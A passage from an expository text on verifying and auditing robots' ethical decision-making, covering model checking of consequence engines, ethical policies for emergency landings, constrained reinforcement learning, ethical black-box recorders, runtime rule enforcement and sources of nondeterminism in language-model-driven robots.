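A ban and a sum of harms lead to properties of different shapes. For robot D, the property could be

□( B *collides*(*a*) ⇒ ¬*selects*(*a*) ) for every action *a*,

and for robot C, where *harm*(*a*) is the total harm it predicts from *a*,

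□( *selects*(*a*) ⇒ *harm*(*a*) ≤ *harm*(*b*) ) for all available actions *a* and *b*.

The first property concerns one action at a time, while the second concerns how the chosen action compares with every alternative. An engineer can check the same program for both. If the inputs include a case with more than 100 falls, robot C fails the first property and robot D fails the second, so she can tell the robots apart.

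The first property also fails for robot D if every available action ends in a collision. The engineer can see this case in the counterexample and then try to prove a weaker property, that the robot selects an action ending in a collision only when every alternative also ends in one.

### The hole scenario on a grid

Dennis and colleagues applied model checking to the consequence engine in 2015. The arena in the original experiment had infinitely many possible positions, so they replaced it with a 5-by-5 grid. The hole was in the centre, and the robot and two people started in a column along one side. At each step the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each person had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

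They proved that the robot always reached its goal, but they could not prove that neither person ever fell. In several situations the hole lay between the robot and a person, so the robot could not reach her in a straight line without falling in first. They therefore added two perceptions for each person, one that she was in danger and one that the robot had a safe path to her. These did not affect the robot's behaviour, but properties could now refer to them. For the first person, they proved that

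□( B *danger*(person 1) ∧ B *path*(person 1) ⇒ □ ¬B *fallen*(person 1) ).

If the robot ever believes that she is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, it never later believes that she has fallen. They proved the same for the second person.

Dennis and her co-authors had not necessarily expected both proofs to succeed, because the robot would have to choose between the two people if both moved towards the hole at once. But whenever both did, the hole cut the robot off from the second person, so the condition about a safe path was not met for that person. This was an accident of the set-up. The people had to move at least once before the robot could tell that they were in danger, and by then it had gone to the far corner, the square nearest its goal that it could reach safely.

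The team then exported the program to PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities. The first person fell with probability 0 and the second with probability 0.71875. The second figure is exact (23/32) because PRISM calculates it from the 50 per cent chances instead of estimating it from trials. This result is compatible with the proved rescue property, which covers only people the robot believes it can reach.

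The figures do not predict what the physical robots would do. Those robots saved at least one of the two people in 58 per cent of runs, whereas on the grid the first person never falls. Dennis and her co-authors attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, where the robot can reach any square in one step.

### Checking the engine by itself

A property of the engine should not depend on where the hole is, so the team removed the grid and gave the engine four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: a human falls into the hole, the robot falls in, a human is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. This makes 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four, and the checker explored them all.

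The engine keeps the actions with the lowest total severity, first for humans and then for robots. The team proved that if the engine selects an action that lets a human fall, it predicts that the other three actions would let a human fall too. They also proved that if the engine selects an action that makes the robot fall into the hole, each alternative would lead to the robot falling in, a human falling in or a collision involving a human.

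A check like this could catch a typing error. Suppose a programmer enters 40 instead of 4 as the severity of a collision. The engine would then let a person fall, for a total of 10, even though the other actions only involve a collision. The checker would return this case as a counterexample.

However, the first of these properties fails just outside the cases the checker explored, in which an action could involve at most one human collision. If saving someone takes three collisions, the engine lets her fall, although another action would have saved her. Checking "every combination" covers only combinations of the inputs that somebody chose to include.

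The proofs also apply to the rewritten engine, not to the weighted sum that ran on the robots in 2014. Extending them to the weighted sum would require a separate argument that the two always make the same choices.

### Why the proof concerns choices

The engine's two properties refer to predicted outcomes. If the simulation wrongly predicts that a collision will stop the walker from falling, the engine may choose the collision and she will fall anyway, even though the property still holds.

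Fisher and colleagues defend this approach for two reasons. First, nobody can build a precise model of the real world, so nobody can prove what an action will do there. Second, people already judge each other this way. We regard someone as acting safely if she has considered the information she has and competently made the safest decision she could. A proof about choices also helps to distinguish a robot that knew about a danger and acted anyway from one whose beliefs were inaccurate.

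A proof about the robot's choices is the right kind of proof for someone who wants to know which principle it applies, because a false belief about the scene doesn't change the principle. But the proof doesn't guarantee the safety of the person walking towards the hole, because a robot with a false belief can apply its principle correctly and still fail to prevent the fall.

To draw conclusions about results, engineers have to add assumptions. Fisher and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. They proved that if the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found somebody or that the area is empty. The robot could be wrong, for example because a survivor is under rubble. If they assume that its sensors detect people accurately and its motors work correctly, they can prove the stronger property that either it finds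 the person or the area really is empty. These assumptions need their own evidence, such as tests of the sensors. If they hold in 99 per cent of situations, the proof guarantees the result only in those.

### When every option breaks a rule

Proofs can also cover situations where the robot has no acceptable option. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) gave an agent an ethical policy, a list of principles ranked by how serious it is to violate them. They proved that the agent executes the plan it believes is the most ethical of those available. A 2013 version of the work, on autonomous vehicles, split this into two properties. The agent never executes a plan it knows to be unethical unless it has no ethical plan, and if every plan violates some principle, it executes the least unethical one.

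*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* describes how the team tested such a policy on an unmanned aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. The policy treats harm to people as the most serious violation, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property.

| Landing site | Principle violated |
|---|---|
| Field containing people | Do not harm people |
| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property |
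| Empty public road | Do not damage property |
| Empty field | None |

The checker tried every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available. If the only options are the road and the field with power lines, landing on either violates the same principle once, so the policy rates them equally. An engineer who wants the aircraft to prefer one needs to add another principle or a tie-breaking rule, and then check that too.

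The definition of a principle also affects what a proof shows about the aircraft's ethics. In this policy, a principle makes it unethical to "allow or cause" the bad state, whereas Robot D's ban covers only collisions that the robot itself causes. The policy's version of "Do not harm people" therefore doesn't distinguish doing harm from letting it happen, although the rule sounds deontological and many deontologists consider that distinction essential.

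In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) applied model checking to a controller that they also ran on real robots. They describe it as the first robot controller with formally verified ethical reasoning. An ethical governor can only block what other software proposes, so they added a planner that proposes interventions. If a person seems to be heading for danger, the planner suggests points where the robot could intercept her. The controller simulates each option, and an ethical module compares the predictions. They tested the module with Asimov's three laws, which require a robot to protect humans, obey them and protect itself, in that order of priority.

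The team wrote the ethical module in an agent language based on Python and built a translator that turns its code into a form Agent Java PathFinder can check. The checked code is therefore closer to what the robot runs than it was in 2015, when the team rewrote the whole engine, but the proof applies to the robot only if the translator is correct.

The team gave the module two or three candidate tasks. For each pair of tasks and each law, the checker tried the cases where the first task was better, the second was better, and the two were equal. The team proved, for instance, that if the module chose a task that violated the third law, every alternative violated the first or second. This establishes that the module applies Asimov's laws in the right order, but not that robots should follow them.

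### Constraints on learned policies

All these proofs concern handwritten decision procedures. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) try to give a similar guarantee for a policy (a table that assigns an action to every state) that an algorithm develops. The policy should achieve its mission as well as possible while satisfying a deontic constraint, which concerns what the agent ought to do.

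The algorithm works on a model that lists the states, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for every state. The value of a policy is the expected total reward,

*V* = E[ *R*(*s*₀) + *γR*(*s*₁) + *γ*²*R*(*s*₂) + … ],

where *s*₀, *s*₁ and so on are the states the robot passes through, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A typical constraint is that the robot must reach its goal without first entering a hazard, with a probability of at least *λ*.

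1. Start with a policy that satisfies the constraint.
2. In each state, calculate for every action the probability of satisfying the constraint if the robot takes that action and then follows its current policy.
3. Discard the actions for which this probability is below *λ*.
4. Among the rest, switch to the action with the highest value if this is an improvement.
5. Repeat until no state's action changes.

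Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on two small models. In the first, with four states, the robot had to reach a certain state with a probability of at least 0.4. The algorithm raised the policy's value from 69.98 to 71.05, the highest possible, and the probability of reaching the state from 0.44 to 1. In the second, a robot on a grid needed a probability of at least 0.85 of reaching a goal without entering a hazard. The best policy had a value of 168.42 and a probability of 0.9, but the algorithm stopped at a worse policy that no single change could improve. When the researchers let it try random actions as well, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

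Makarova and Abbas also offer a proof that every policy along the way satisfies the constraint, but the published filter seems to leave a gap. Suppose a hospital robot must reach a ward without touching anyone, with a probability of at least 0.5. It enters the corridor safely with probability 0.6. From there, a slow route always succeeds, giving an overall probability of 0.6, and a fast route with a higher reward succeeds half the time. The filter accepts the fast route because its probability from the corridor is 0.5, but the overall probability is then only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which violates the constraint. Checking the finished policy from its starting state would reveal the problem, and Makarova and Abbas included this check in their experiments.

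The constraint looks deontological because no amount of mission reward can justify breaking it, but the logic behind it, Expected Act Utilitarianism, derives duties from values. In this logic, an agent ought to bring about whatever holds under the actions with the highest expected value. So the robot has a duty to avoid the hazard because doing so is best by a second measure of value, separate from the mission's rewards. Makarova and Abbas never write this measure down. They point out that doing so could be circular, because it would first require a rule for which courses of events are best, and the duty was supposed to provide that rule. The finished policy therefore fits both a deontological and a consequentialist description. Checking that the policy meets the threshold can't establish which description is right.

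The algorithm needs a complete table of states and probabilities, which nobody has for a robot that uses a neural network to steer from camera images. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe other methods in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*. Researchers can use mathematical solvers to prove some properties of trained networks, or put a "shield" around a learning agent that provably keeps it within safety constraints. They add that methods for networks still struggle with large systems and can express only a limited range of properties, while shields depend on a simplified model of the environment that is both correct and useful.

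### Wrong specifications

The value of a proof depends on which property it proves. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* distinguishes properties that test whether a program correctly implements an ethical theory from those that test whether it makes the right choice in a particular scenario. The smart home that would not evacuate applied its theory correctly but made the wrong choice. At night people need the lights on to find their way out, but the home's model counted this as slightly bad because lights use electricity. Under double effect, the lights were therefore a forbidden means to safety, so the home left everyone in the fire.

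The researchers tried to prove that the home always evacuates in a fire, day or night. The problem was that people need the lights to see at night, and the theory ruled out turning them on because the model treated the use of electricity, a bad effect, as a step towards safety. The researchers argue that asking the people affected to approve the model cannot replace such a check, because many of them would not notice the problem. A daytime test could also miss it, since nobody needs the lights then. The researchers could not at first agree on a remedy, but they now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further effect of the lights being on, so that the same theory no longer rules out the lights.

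Scenario checks need an agreed answer. Everyone agrees that people should leave a burning house, but there is no such agreement on many trolley problems. In those cases engineers can still prove that a robot follows its principle, but not that its verdict is right.

Rules that seem clear by themselves may also conflict. Fisher and colleagues translated some aviation rules into logic. One requires an aircraft to turn right if it meets another head-on, and a second requires it to make all turns to the left near an airfield unless told otherwise. No program can satisfy both if two aircraft meet head-on near an airfield without other instructions. Trying to verify a set of rules can reveal such conflicts. Some norms are harder to state as properties at all, such as Farrell and colleagues' example "be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate".

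Errors in the logic itself are easier to overlook. In the proof about the grid, the first □ covers the whole formula. If it covered only the condition, the formula would apply only to runs in which the person was in danger and reachable at every moment. Somebody could then prove the formula without learning anything about a person who was in danger only briefly.

### Wrong predictions

The grid also shows how a correct choice can lead to harm when it rests on a limited prediction. The consequence engine simulates one action at a time, so, as Dennis and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot predict that a harmless action may leave the robot with only harmful ones. When the robot moved to the far corner, nobody seemed to be in danger and the move itself hurt no one. But it put the hole between the robot and the second person, who then fell in most runs. A better filter would not have prevented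 this, because the engine needed to simulate further ahead.

A robot that relies on descriptions of its options has the same problem. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) presents a small program that compares actions by ranked properties, such as protection of life (priority 100) and truthfulness (priority 50). It starts at the highest priority and selects the action with fewer violations at the first level where the two differ. If an attacker asks where someone is, the program selects a lie over the truth, because the truth endangers that person's life. If two actions have the same violations at every level, it reports that it cannot decide instead of choosing arbitrarily.

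However, the program receives only statements such as "this action endangers human life", which it cannot check. Another of its properties forbids manipulation, but Drechsler and Plump point out that if other software wrongly classifies a manipulative message as harmless, the program can reason correctly and still make an inappropriate choice. Any guarantee therefore depends on both the specification and the model of the world.

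### Too many states to search

Even with a good specification and accurate predictions, the search may be too large to finish. With 10 yes-or-no perceptions, an agent has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs at each step, and with 30 it has more than a billion. The ethical module that Bremner and her co-authors checked would have the same problem with more tasks. Three tasks form three pairs, which gives 3³ = 27 combinations for each law, while ten tasks form 45 pairs and about 3 × 10²¹ combinations.

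Engineers can reduce the search by checking each part of a robot separately. They might prove that the agent chooses correctly if its perceptions are accurate, use another method to show that the perceptions are accurate, and combine the two results. But Farrell and colleagues consider it an open question how to combine evidence from different methods, or even how to be sure that the methods verify the same property. They describe the assurance of autonomous systems in general as unresolved.

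### Limits on computation

The robot also faces a computational limit, because it has to work out what its principle requires before it can act. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) studies how much computation consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics demand. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube, and intractable if the number grows exponentially.

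The robot in the hole scenario has four actions, so it needs only four simulations to look one step ahead. It would need 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, to compare all plans of 20 steps. Following rules does not necessarily avoid this problem, because working out what a general rule implies or how other agents will respond can be just as hard. Stenseke found such difficulties in every category examined and concluded that perfect moral machines are impossible.

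That conclusion applies to machines that must always find the ideal answer, and it is based on the number of steps needed in the worst case. A robot can settle for a good answer by considering fewer options or looking less far ahead. Engineers can still prove that it chooses the best of the options it considers. This is weaker than proving that it does what consequentialism requires, because an option it never considered might have been better.

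No algorithm for checking robot programs can determine, for every possible program, whether the robot will ever deliberately collide with someone. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it eventually halts. Suppose a checking algorithm could always predict collisions. To find out whether some program *P* halts, one could write a robot program that first runs *P*, without moving, and then drives into the nearest person. The robot would collide with someone if and only if *P* halts, so the checking algorithm would solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable.

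Proofs about particular robots are still possible. Turing's result rules out only a method that works for every program, and engineers can write programs that are easy to check. The consequence engine goes through a finite list of actions, filters it once for each type of actor and stops. The grid had a finite number of states, so an exhaustive search would always end. Any real robot also has finite memory and therefore finitely many states, but 300 yes-or-no variables already allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them, so the design has to keep the number small enough to search.

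Large language models do not meet that condition. Drechsler and Plump consider it unrealistic to verify the internal workings of an arbitrary language model with current techniques. They recommend specifying its interfaces with other software, such as the commands it can issue, and formally checking the critical decisions there. In a robot, for example, a language model could suggest actions and a small verified program could choose among them. Engineers could then prove that the program never chooses an action labelled as a collision when one without that label is available. But the language model would still suggest and label the actions, so it could leave out the only one that would save the walker.

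## Checking and recording decisions while the robot runs

An investigator who wants to know why a robot bumped into a woman needs a record that the robot made at the time. Even a proof done before deployment that covers every choice the program might make can't explain a specific incident. Engineers can also add a program that checks the robot's decisions as it makes them and overrides those that break a rule.

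### What a record must contain

A record of a decision is complete if someone can feed it back into the robot's program and get the same action. The table shows what such a record would contain in the hole scenario for a robot with the consequence engine, which filters actions first by harm to humans and then by harm to robots.

| Entry | Logged value | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
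| Perceived state | A person is walking towards the hole | To tell a mistake about the scene from a moral choice |
| Options considered | Ahead left, straight ahead, ahead right, stand still | To see whether a better action was missing |
| Predicted outcomes | Ahead right: robot and person collide. Straight ahead: both fall. Other two: person falls | To compare the prediction with what happened |
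| Rules in force | Collision 4, fall 10; humans before robots; version 7 | An update may have changed them since |
| Options removed | By harm to humans: all but ahead right. By harm to robots: none | To see which rule narrowed the choice |
| Random draw | None | To repeat the choice exactly |
| Action sent | Ahead right | To compare the decision with the movement that followed |

The filter for harm to humans determined the robot's action in this case, since it left only one option. The record alone does not show which facts or settings produced that result.

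### Rerunning one decision

To find out, the investigator can rerun the decision, first with every entry unchanged and then with one entry changed at a time. If the unchanged rerun returns a different action from the logged one, the record is incomplete, perhaps because the program used a random number or a memory of earlier events that nobody logged. When she changes an entry, the program has to recalculate everything that depends on it. For example, if she relabels the walker as luggage, the predicted outcomes can no longer include a human falling into the hole.

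Suppose that the robot's goal lies ahead, so moving ahead left brings it closer than standing still.

| Changed entry | Options left after the first filter | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ahead right | Ahead right |
| The collision would damage the robot as badly as a fall | Ahead right | Ahead right |
| A collision scores 9 | Ahead right | Ahead right |
| A collision scores 11 | The other three | Ahead left |
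| Robots come before humans | Ahead left, stand still | Ahead left |
| The moving object is luggage | All four | Ahead left |

The danger to the robot did not affect its decision. But the robot would have let the walker fall if it had mistaken her for luggage, scored a collision as more harmful than a fall, or prioritized robots over humans. It would therefore be misleading to give only one of these factors as the reason. Together, they show that the robot accepted a smaller harm to a human to prevent a larger one.

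Reruns can also distinguish robots C and D, which both let a single walker fall. If the investigator lowers robot C's collision score from 1000 to 5, robot C collides in the rerun. Robot D has no such score, and its action changes only if she deletes its ban on collisions. She can add 101 walkers to the logged scene and rerun it to test a case with greater potential harm without putting anyone at risk.

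Changing one entry at a time can miss a rule that mattered. Suppose a robot has a ban on collisions and a speed limit near people, and both rule out moving ahead and to the right. Deleting either rule alone leaves the action unchanged, so neither seems to have had any effect. The investigator has to delete both at once to see the difference. With 10 rules there are 45 pairs to try, and 1,023 combinations of one or more rules. A log that lists every rule forbidding an option, rather than only the first, saves work.

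### A reasoning log from real robots

Bremner and colleagues built a log of this kind into their robot controller, which applies Asimov's laws in order of priority. The controller compared its options about once a second. The log stored the positions of the robots, the options and their scores, the controller's beliefs, the rule it applied and the result of each comparison, all with time stamps. The team ran trials with two NAO humanoid robots, one of which played the human, in an arena with a dangerous object and a safe one.

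Two of the trials differ only in whether the human has given the robot an order. In both, the human stands still and the robot's goal is the dangerous object. When the goal is the robot's own, it goes to the safe object instead. When the human has ordered it to go to the dangerous object, it obeys. According to the log, it did not compare the dangers it faced in that trial, because obedience ranks above self-preservation. The order therefore determined the robot's choice. Each published trial is a single run, though the team describes it as representative of several.

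In another trial the human walked towards danger, and the robot could go to either of the two objects or to one of three points where it might intercept the human. The comparison for human safety ruled out both objects and the farthest point. Both remaining points were close enough to the danger to breach the robot's own safety limit, and the robot chose the one that was safer for itself. That was also the earliest of the three points, so someone who saw only the robot's movements might wrongly conclude that it intercepts people as early as possible.

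The team later added a rule favouring points where the robot would wait longer for the human, and the robot chose the second point. But they had also reduced the distance that counts as dangerous from 1.5 metres to 1 metre. The new rule ranks below self-preservation, so under the old limit self-preservation would still have decided between the two points. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds are part of the robot's ethics. Someone reading a record that listed the rules without the thresholds would wrongly conclude that the new rule alone changed the robot's choice.

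### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that all robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. Charisi and colleagues added that the recorder should store the internal states of the robot's ethical governor, so that investigators could discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. In 2017 they thought researchers still had to work out which data to record, how often, for how long, and how to protect people's privacy.

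*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a draft standard for a box that records data from a robot that interacts with people. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The draft notes that a robot would break this principle if it consulted its own box to answer "Why did you just do that?" According to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), the project had already developed and tested model boxes for two robots, the e-puck and the MiRo.

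The draft has fields for motor positions, sensor readings, camera images, sound and text commands. An optional field holds a code for the robot's decision and a short reason, such as "obstacle detected". The robot's version number is also optional. The draft has no standard fields for rejected options, predicted outcomes or the rules in force, although manufacturers can define their own. A box could therefore comply with the draft without containing enough data to rerun any of the robot's decisions.

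By default, the box records motors and short-range sensors every 2 seconds and camera images every 10 seconds, and the draft's sample record stores the decision alongside the wheel angles. The robot in the 2014 hole experiments reconsidered its action every half second, so a box that sampled it every 2 seconds would miss three out of four decisions. It could easily miss the moments when the robot switched from one walker to the other and ended up saving neither. Recording every decision when it happens, as the draft specifies for users' commands, would avoid this.

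When the box is full, new records overwrite the oldest. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, while car recorders keep as little as 30 seconds. A box that holds 400 records and adds one every 2 seconds would cover the last 13 minutes. That is probably enough to investigate a collision, but not if a patient learns a day later that a care robot has shared her medical data.

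Each record also carries a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, which can reveal accidental damage but offers little protection against tampering, because anyone who altered a record could calculate a new code to match. An investigator who does not trust the robot's operator would need a stronger safeguard.

IEEE 7001, a broader standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers the transparency of autonomous systems. It defines testable levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators. An investigator may want to see every comparison the robot made, whereas a user who has just seen it turn away from her probably wants a one-sentence explanation.

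### Enforcing rules on a running robot

A record helps only after the event, whereas an enforcement program intervenes while the robot is running, as Arkin's governor was designed to do with weapons. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues developed an enforcement program for a care robot that helps people with diabetes exercise and keep to a diet (*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, 2026). It enforces nine social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules.

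Each SLEEC rule has a default and a list of exceptions. One of them works as follows.

- If the patient is not exercising, show her the next exercise after one minute,
- unless she did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage her,
- unless the robot has already encouraged her, in which case ask her how she wants to continue,
- unless the exercises have caused her physical problems, in which case tell her the session is suspended and alert a nurse.

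The four conditions are *C*₀ to *C*₃, and the four responses are *O*₀ to *O*₃. The program checks the conditions in order and stops at the first false one. The robot carries out *O*ᵢ if *C*₀ to *C*ᵢ are all true and the next condition, if there is one, is false.

If a patient has completed all her repetitions and is in pain, the second condition is false, so the program never reaches the fourth, and the robot shows her the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues placed the check for physical problems after encouragement to distinguish these problems from a lack of motivation, and they leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary software. But someone who read only the last line would probably expect the robot to alert a nurse whenever exercise causes a patient pain.

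The researchers label each clause with the principles it serves or sacrifices. Suspending the session, for instance, puts avoiding harm and respecting the patient's dignity ahead of the benefits of exercise. The designers weighed these principles when they wrote and ordered the clauses, so the robot does not weigh them itself. A log can therefore show which clause decided a case, and the clause's label shows which principles the designers had in mind.

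The enforcement program works in a loop.

1. A monitor turns the robot's sensor data into conditions, such as "the patient is not exercising".
2. When a condition changes, an enforcer runs a formal model of the rules.
3. The model returns any responses the rules require, with their delays or deadlines.
4. An executor translates the responses into tasks, which override what the robot had planned.

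Operators can upload new rules while the robot is running, which makes it easier to adapt the robot to a new place or patient. Because the rules can change, the record must include their version. A proof about the old version does not apply to the new one unless someone repeats it for the new rules. Engineers can also monitor the assumptions behind a proof. Bremner and colleagues describe a method that turns these assumptions into a program that runs alongside the robot and reacts if the real environment violates them.

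De Sanctis and colleagues tested the nine rules on 750 cases with randomly chosen conditions, and the program returned the expected response every time. However, they derived the expected responses from the meaning of the rules, so showing the patient in pain the next exercise would have counted as correct. The result is good evidence that the program applies the rules correctly, but it does not show that the rules are right. Four academics who had published on SLEEC rules reviewed the nine rules separately, and their comments led to several changes, including a new rule for patients who complain of being tired.

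On average, the robot received its instruction 76.1 milliseconds after a change in conditions, and the longest delay was 104 milliseconds. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 11 centimetres in 76 milliseconds. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds on average, and handling data and passing messages took the rest. The tests used a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, with simulated perceptions and most of the enforcement software on a separate workstation.

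The researchers also demonstrated the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot, but the prototype did not yet include the delays and deadlines. The trial shows that the approach can work on such a robot, but not how reliably it works.

In tests with artificial rule sets of 20 to 1,200 clauses, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses about quadrupled the time. Sets of around 300 clauses still took less than 300 milliseconds.

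### A governor that learns what is unsafe

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, use a learned classifier instead of written rules to decide when to stop a robot arm. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on short descriptions of acts that people had labelled as morally acceptable or unacceptable. The governor reads a description of the arm's next task and calculates a risk score,

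*R* = 0.6*p* + 0.2*U* + 0.2*V*,

where *p* is the classifier's probability that the task is unsafe, *U* is its uncertainty (1 minus the higher of the two class probabilities) and *V* is the variance of those probabilities. If *R* is below a fixed threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe position.

The last two terms add little to the score, since *V* is zero when the classifier is evenly split, which is when *U* is highest, and *V* is highest when the classifier is certain. With the usual formula for sample variance, the two terms together add between 0.075 and 0.1, whatever *p* is. The published scores, which run from about 0.12 to 0.67, fit this calculation. The score is therefore close to 0.6*p* + 0.1, so the threshold on risk is in effect a threshold on the classifier's probability.

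On descriptions that it had not seen in training, the classifier was right about 73 per cent of the time.

| Correct label | Classified as acceptable | Classified as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 1,173 | 324 |
| Unsafe | 419 | 866 |

The classifier missed 419 of 1,285 unsafe descriptions, or about a third, and wrongly flagged about a fifth of the acceptable ones. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe the governor as a conservative safety filter, but a conservative filter should miss fewer unsafe tasks, even if it raises more false alarms. Lowering the threshold would make it more conservative. During training, the error measure on new descriptions rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75, while the error on the training examples fell. The researchers interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the classifier had partly memorised its examples.

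These results are not directly comparable with the SLEEC program's 750 correct responses, because that program was given the conditions and only had to apply written rules to them. The classifier had the harder task of judging whether an act is acceptable from a description in everyday language. It scores only that description, so the score stays the same if someone steps in front of the arm after the governor has approved the task. The researchers intend it to work alongside ordinary safety sensors, and they tested it only on simulated tasks.

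### Whether rules are easier to explain

Alaieri and Vellino claim that decisions based on rules are easier to explain than learned ones. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, broadly agrees. He considers systems built from explicit statements and rules relatively easy to inspect, although writing down the knowledge they need takes work. The two enforcement programs support this. If the care robot suspends a session, its log can identify the clause about physical problems, whereas if the robot arm stops, its log can show that the risk score was 0.67 but not why the classifier rated the task unsafe. An investigator can change words in the description and see which ones affect the score, but she can't tell from this what principle, if any, connects them.

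But this advantage comes from writing the procedure down, and an outcome calculation can be written down too. The consequence engine has no rule about collisions, yet its log still shows why the robot collided with the walker. Bremner and colleagues object that people find it hard to understand decisions based on a single combined score, which is partly why they replaced such a score with ordered comparisons. This objection is fair for a log that contains only the totals. If the log also includes each score and weight, a reader can work out how much a weight would have to change to alter the choice.

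Rules can also be hard to follow. The SLEEC rule about exercise is easy to misread even though it has only four lines, and a set with hundreds of clauses would be much harder to understand. But an explanation of one decision can list just the clauses that applied and any whose removal would have changed the action, and this list may be quite short.

Many robots will combine both approaches. Luckcuck recommends explicit rules for high-level decisions and learned components for jobs such as recognising objects. The explanation then covers only the part of the decision made by rules. "The robot called a nurse because the patient had physical problems" is clear enough, but if a neural network detected those problems, the log may not show what the detection was based on.

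### What a runtime check cannot catch

A runtime check uses the robot's own description of the scene, so if the robot mistakes a person for luggage, the check will not apply its rules about people. The log will repeat the mistake and still look consistent. To find the error, an investigator needs evidence that does not depend on the robot's classification, such as the camera images in a black box. A second sensor might catch the error in time, but only if it does not make the same mistake.

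A missing rule is harder to notice because the enforcement program takes no action. De Sanctis and colleagues assume their rules are complete, so they treat the robot's situation as ethically acceptable when no rule applies. Their nine rules cover exercise, meals and requests for data. If a visitor collapsed next to the robot, none of them would apply, so the program would not intervene and its log would look the same as if nothing had happened.

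A check also cannot choose an option that was never generated. The planner in Bremner and colleagues' robot suggested only points where the robot could intercept the human, and it never suggested calling out a warning. The team acknowledges that its method is unlikely to find the best possible plan. Because a warning was never an option, no rule rejected it and the log has no record of it. An investigator who thinks of it afterwards can add it to the options with a predicted outcome and rerun the decision. If the program then chooses the warning, the robot's principle did not stop it from giving one.

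## Testing whether the robot is deterministic

Rerunning a logged decision reveals why a robot acted only if the robot is deterministic. In that case its decision procedure is a function,

*a* = *f*(*s*, *x*),

where *s* is the robot's internal state, *x* is its input and *a* is its action.

Calling a robot deterministic means little without specifying which part of the robot is deterministic, because the part determines what counts as input.

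| Part covered | Input | What could make the action vary |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical rule | Options with their predicted outcomes | Random draws, order of addition |
| All the software | Sensor readings | The above, plus message timing and load on the computer |
| Whole robot | The physical scene | All of the above, plus sensor noise and wheel slip |

A robot that relies on a shared language model server for its moral choices can get different answers to the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, explains why. The server usually processes requests from many users together, and the answer to one request can change with the number of others. The server's engineers can call it deterministic because it returns the same answers when it receives exactly the same set of requests, but the robot controls only its own request.

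### Random sampling

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and draws one. Suppose a model controlling the robot in the hole scenario gives "rescue" a probability of 0.9 and "stand still" 0.1. If it draws in these proportions, the robot lets the walker fall about one time in ten, although nothing in the scene has changed. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so the robot should rescue her every time.

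Setting the temperature to 0 reduces variation but does not remove it, as *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature 0 and found distinct outputs in about 24 per cent of runs with GPT-4o mini and 9 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a distinct output. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that some reasoning models do not accept temperature 0.

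### Rounding and shared servers

Computers store most fractions approximately and round the result of each addition, so the order of addition can change a total. In double precision, the usual 64-bit format,

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Suppose a robot can take either of two actions, and each would cause three people harms of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The totals are equal, so a consequence engine should keep both actions, and the robot's goal should determine which one it takes. But if the program adds the first action's harms from smallest to largest and the second's from largest to smallest, rounding makes the second total lower by about 10⁻¹⁶, and the engine discards the first action. If the program adds harms in the order in which the sensors detect people, detecting them in a different order can reverse the ranking.

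Rounding alone does not cause this variation. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that the same program on the same hardware makes the same rounding error every time, provided that it adds the numbers in the same order.

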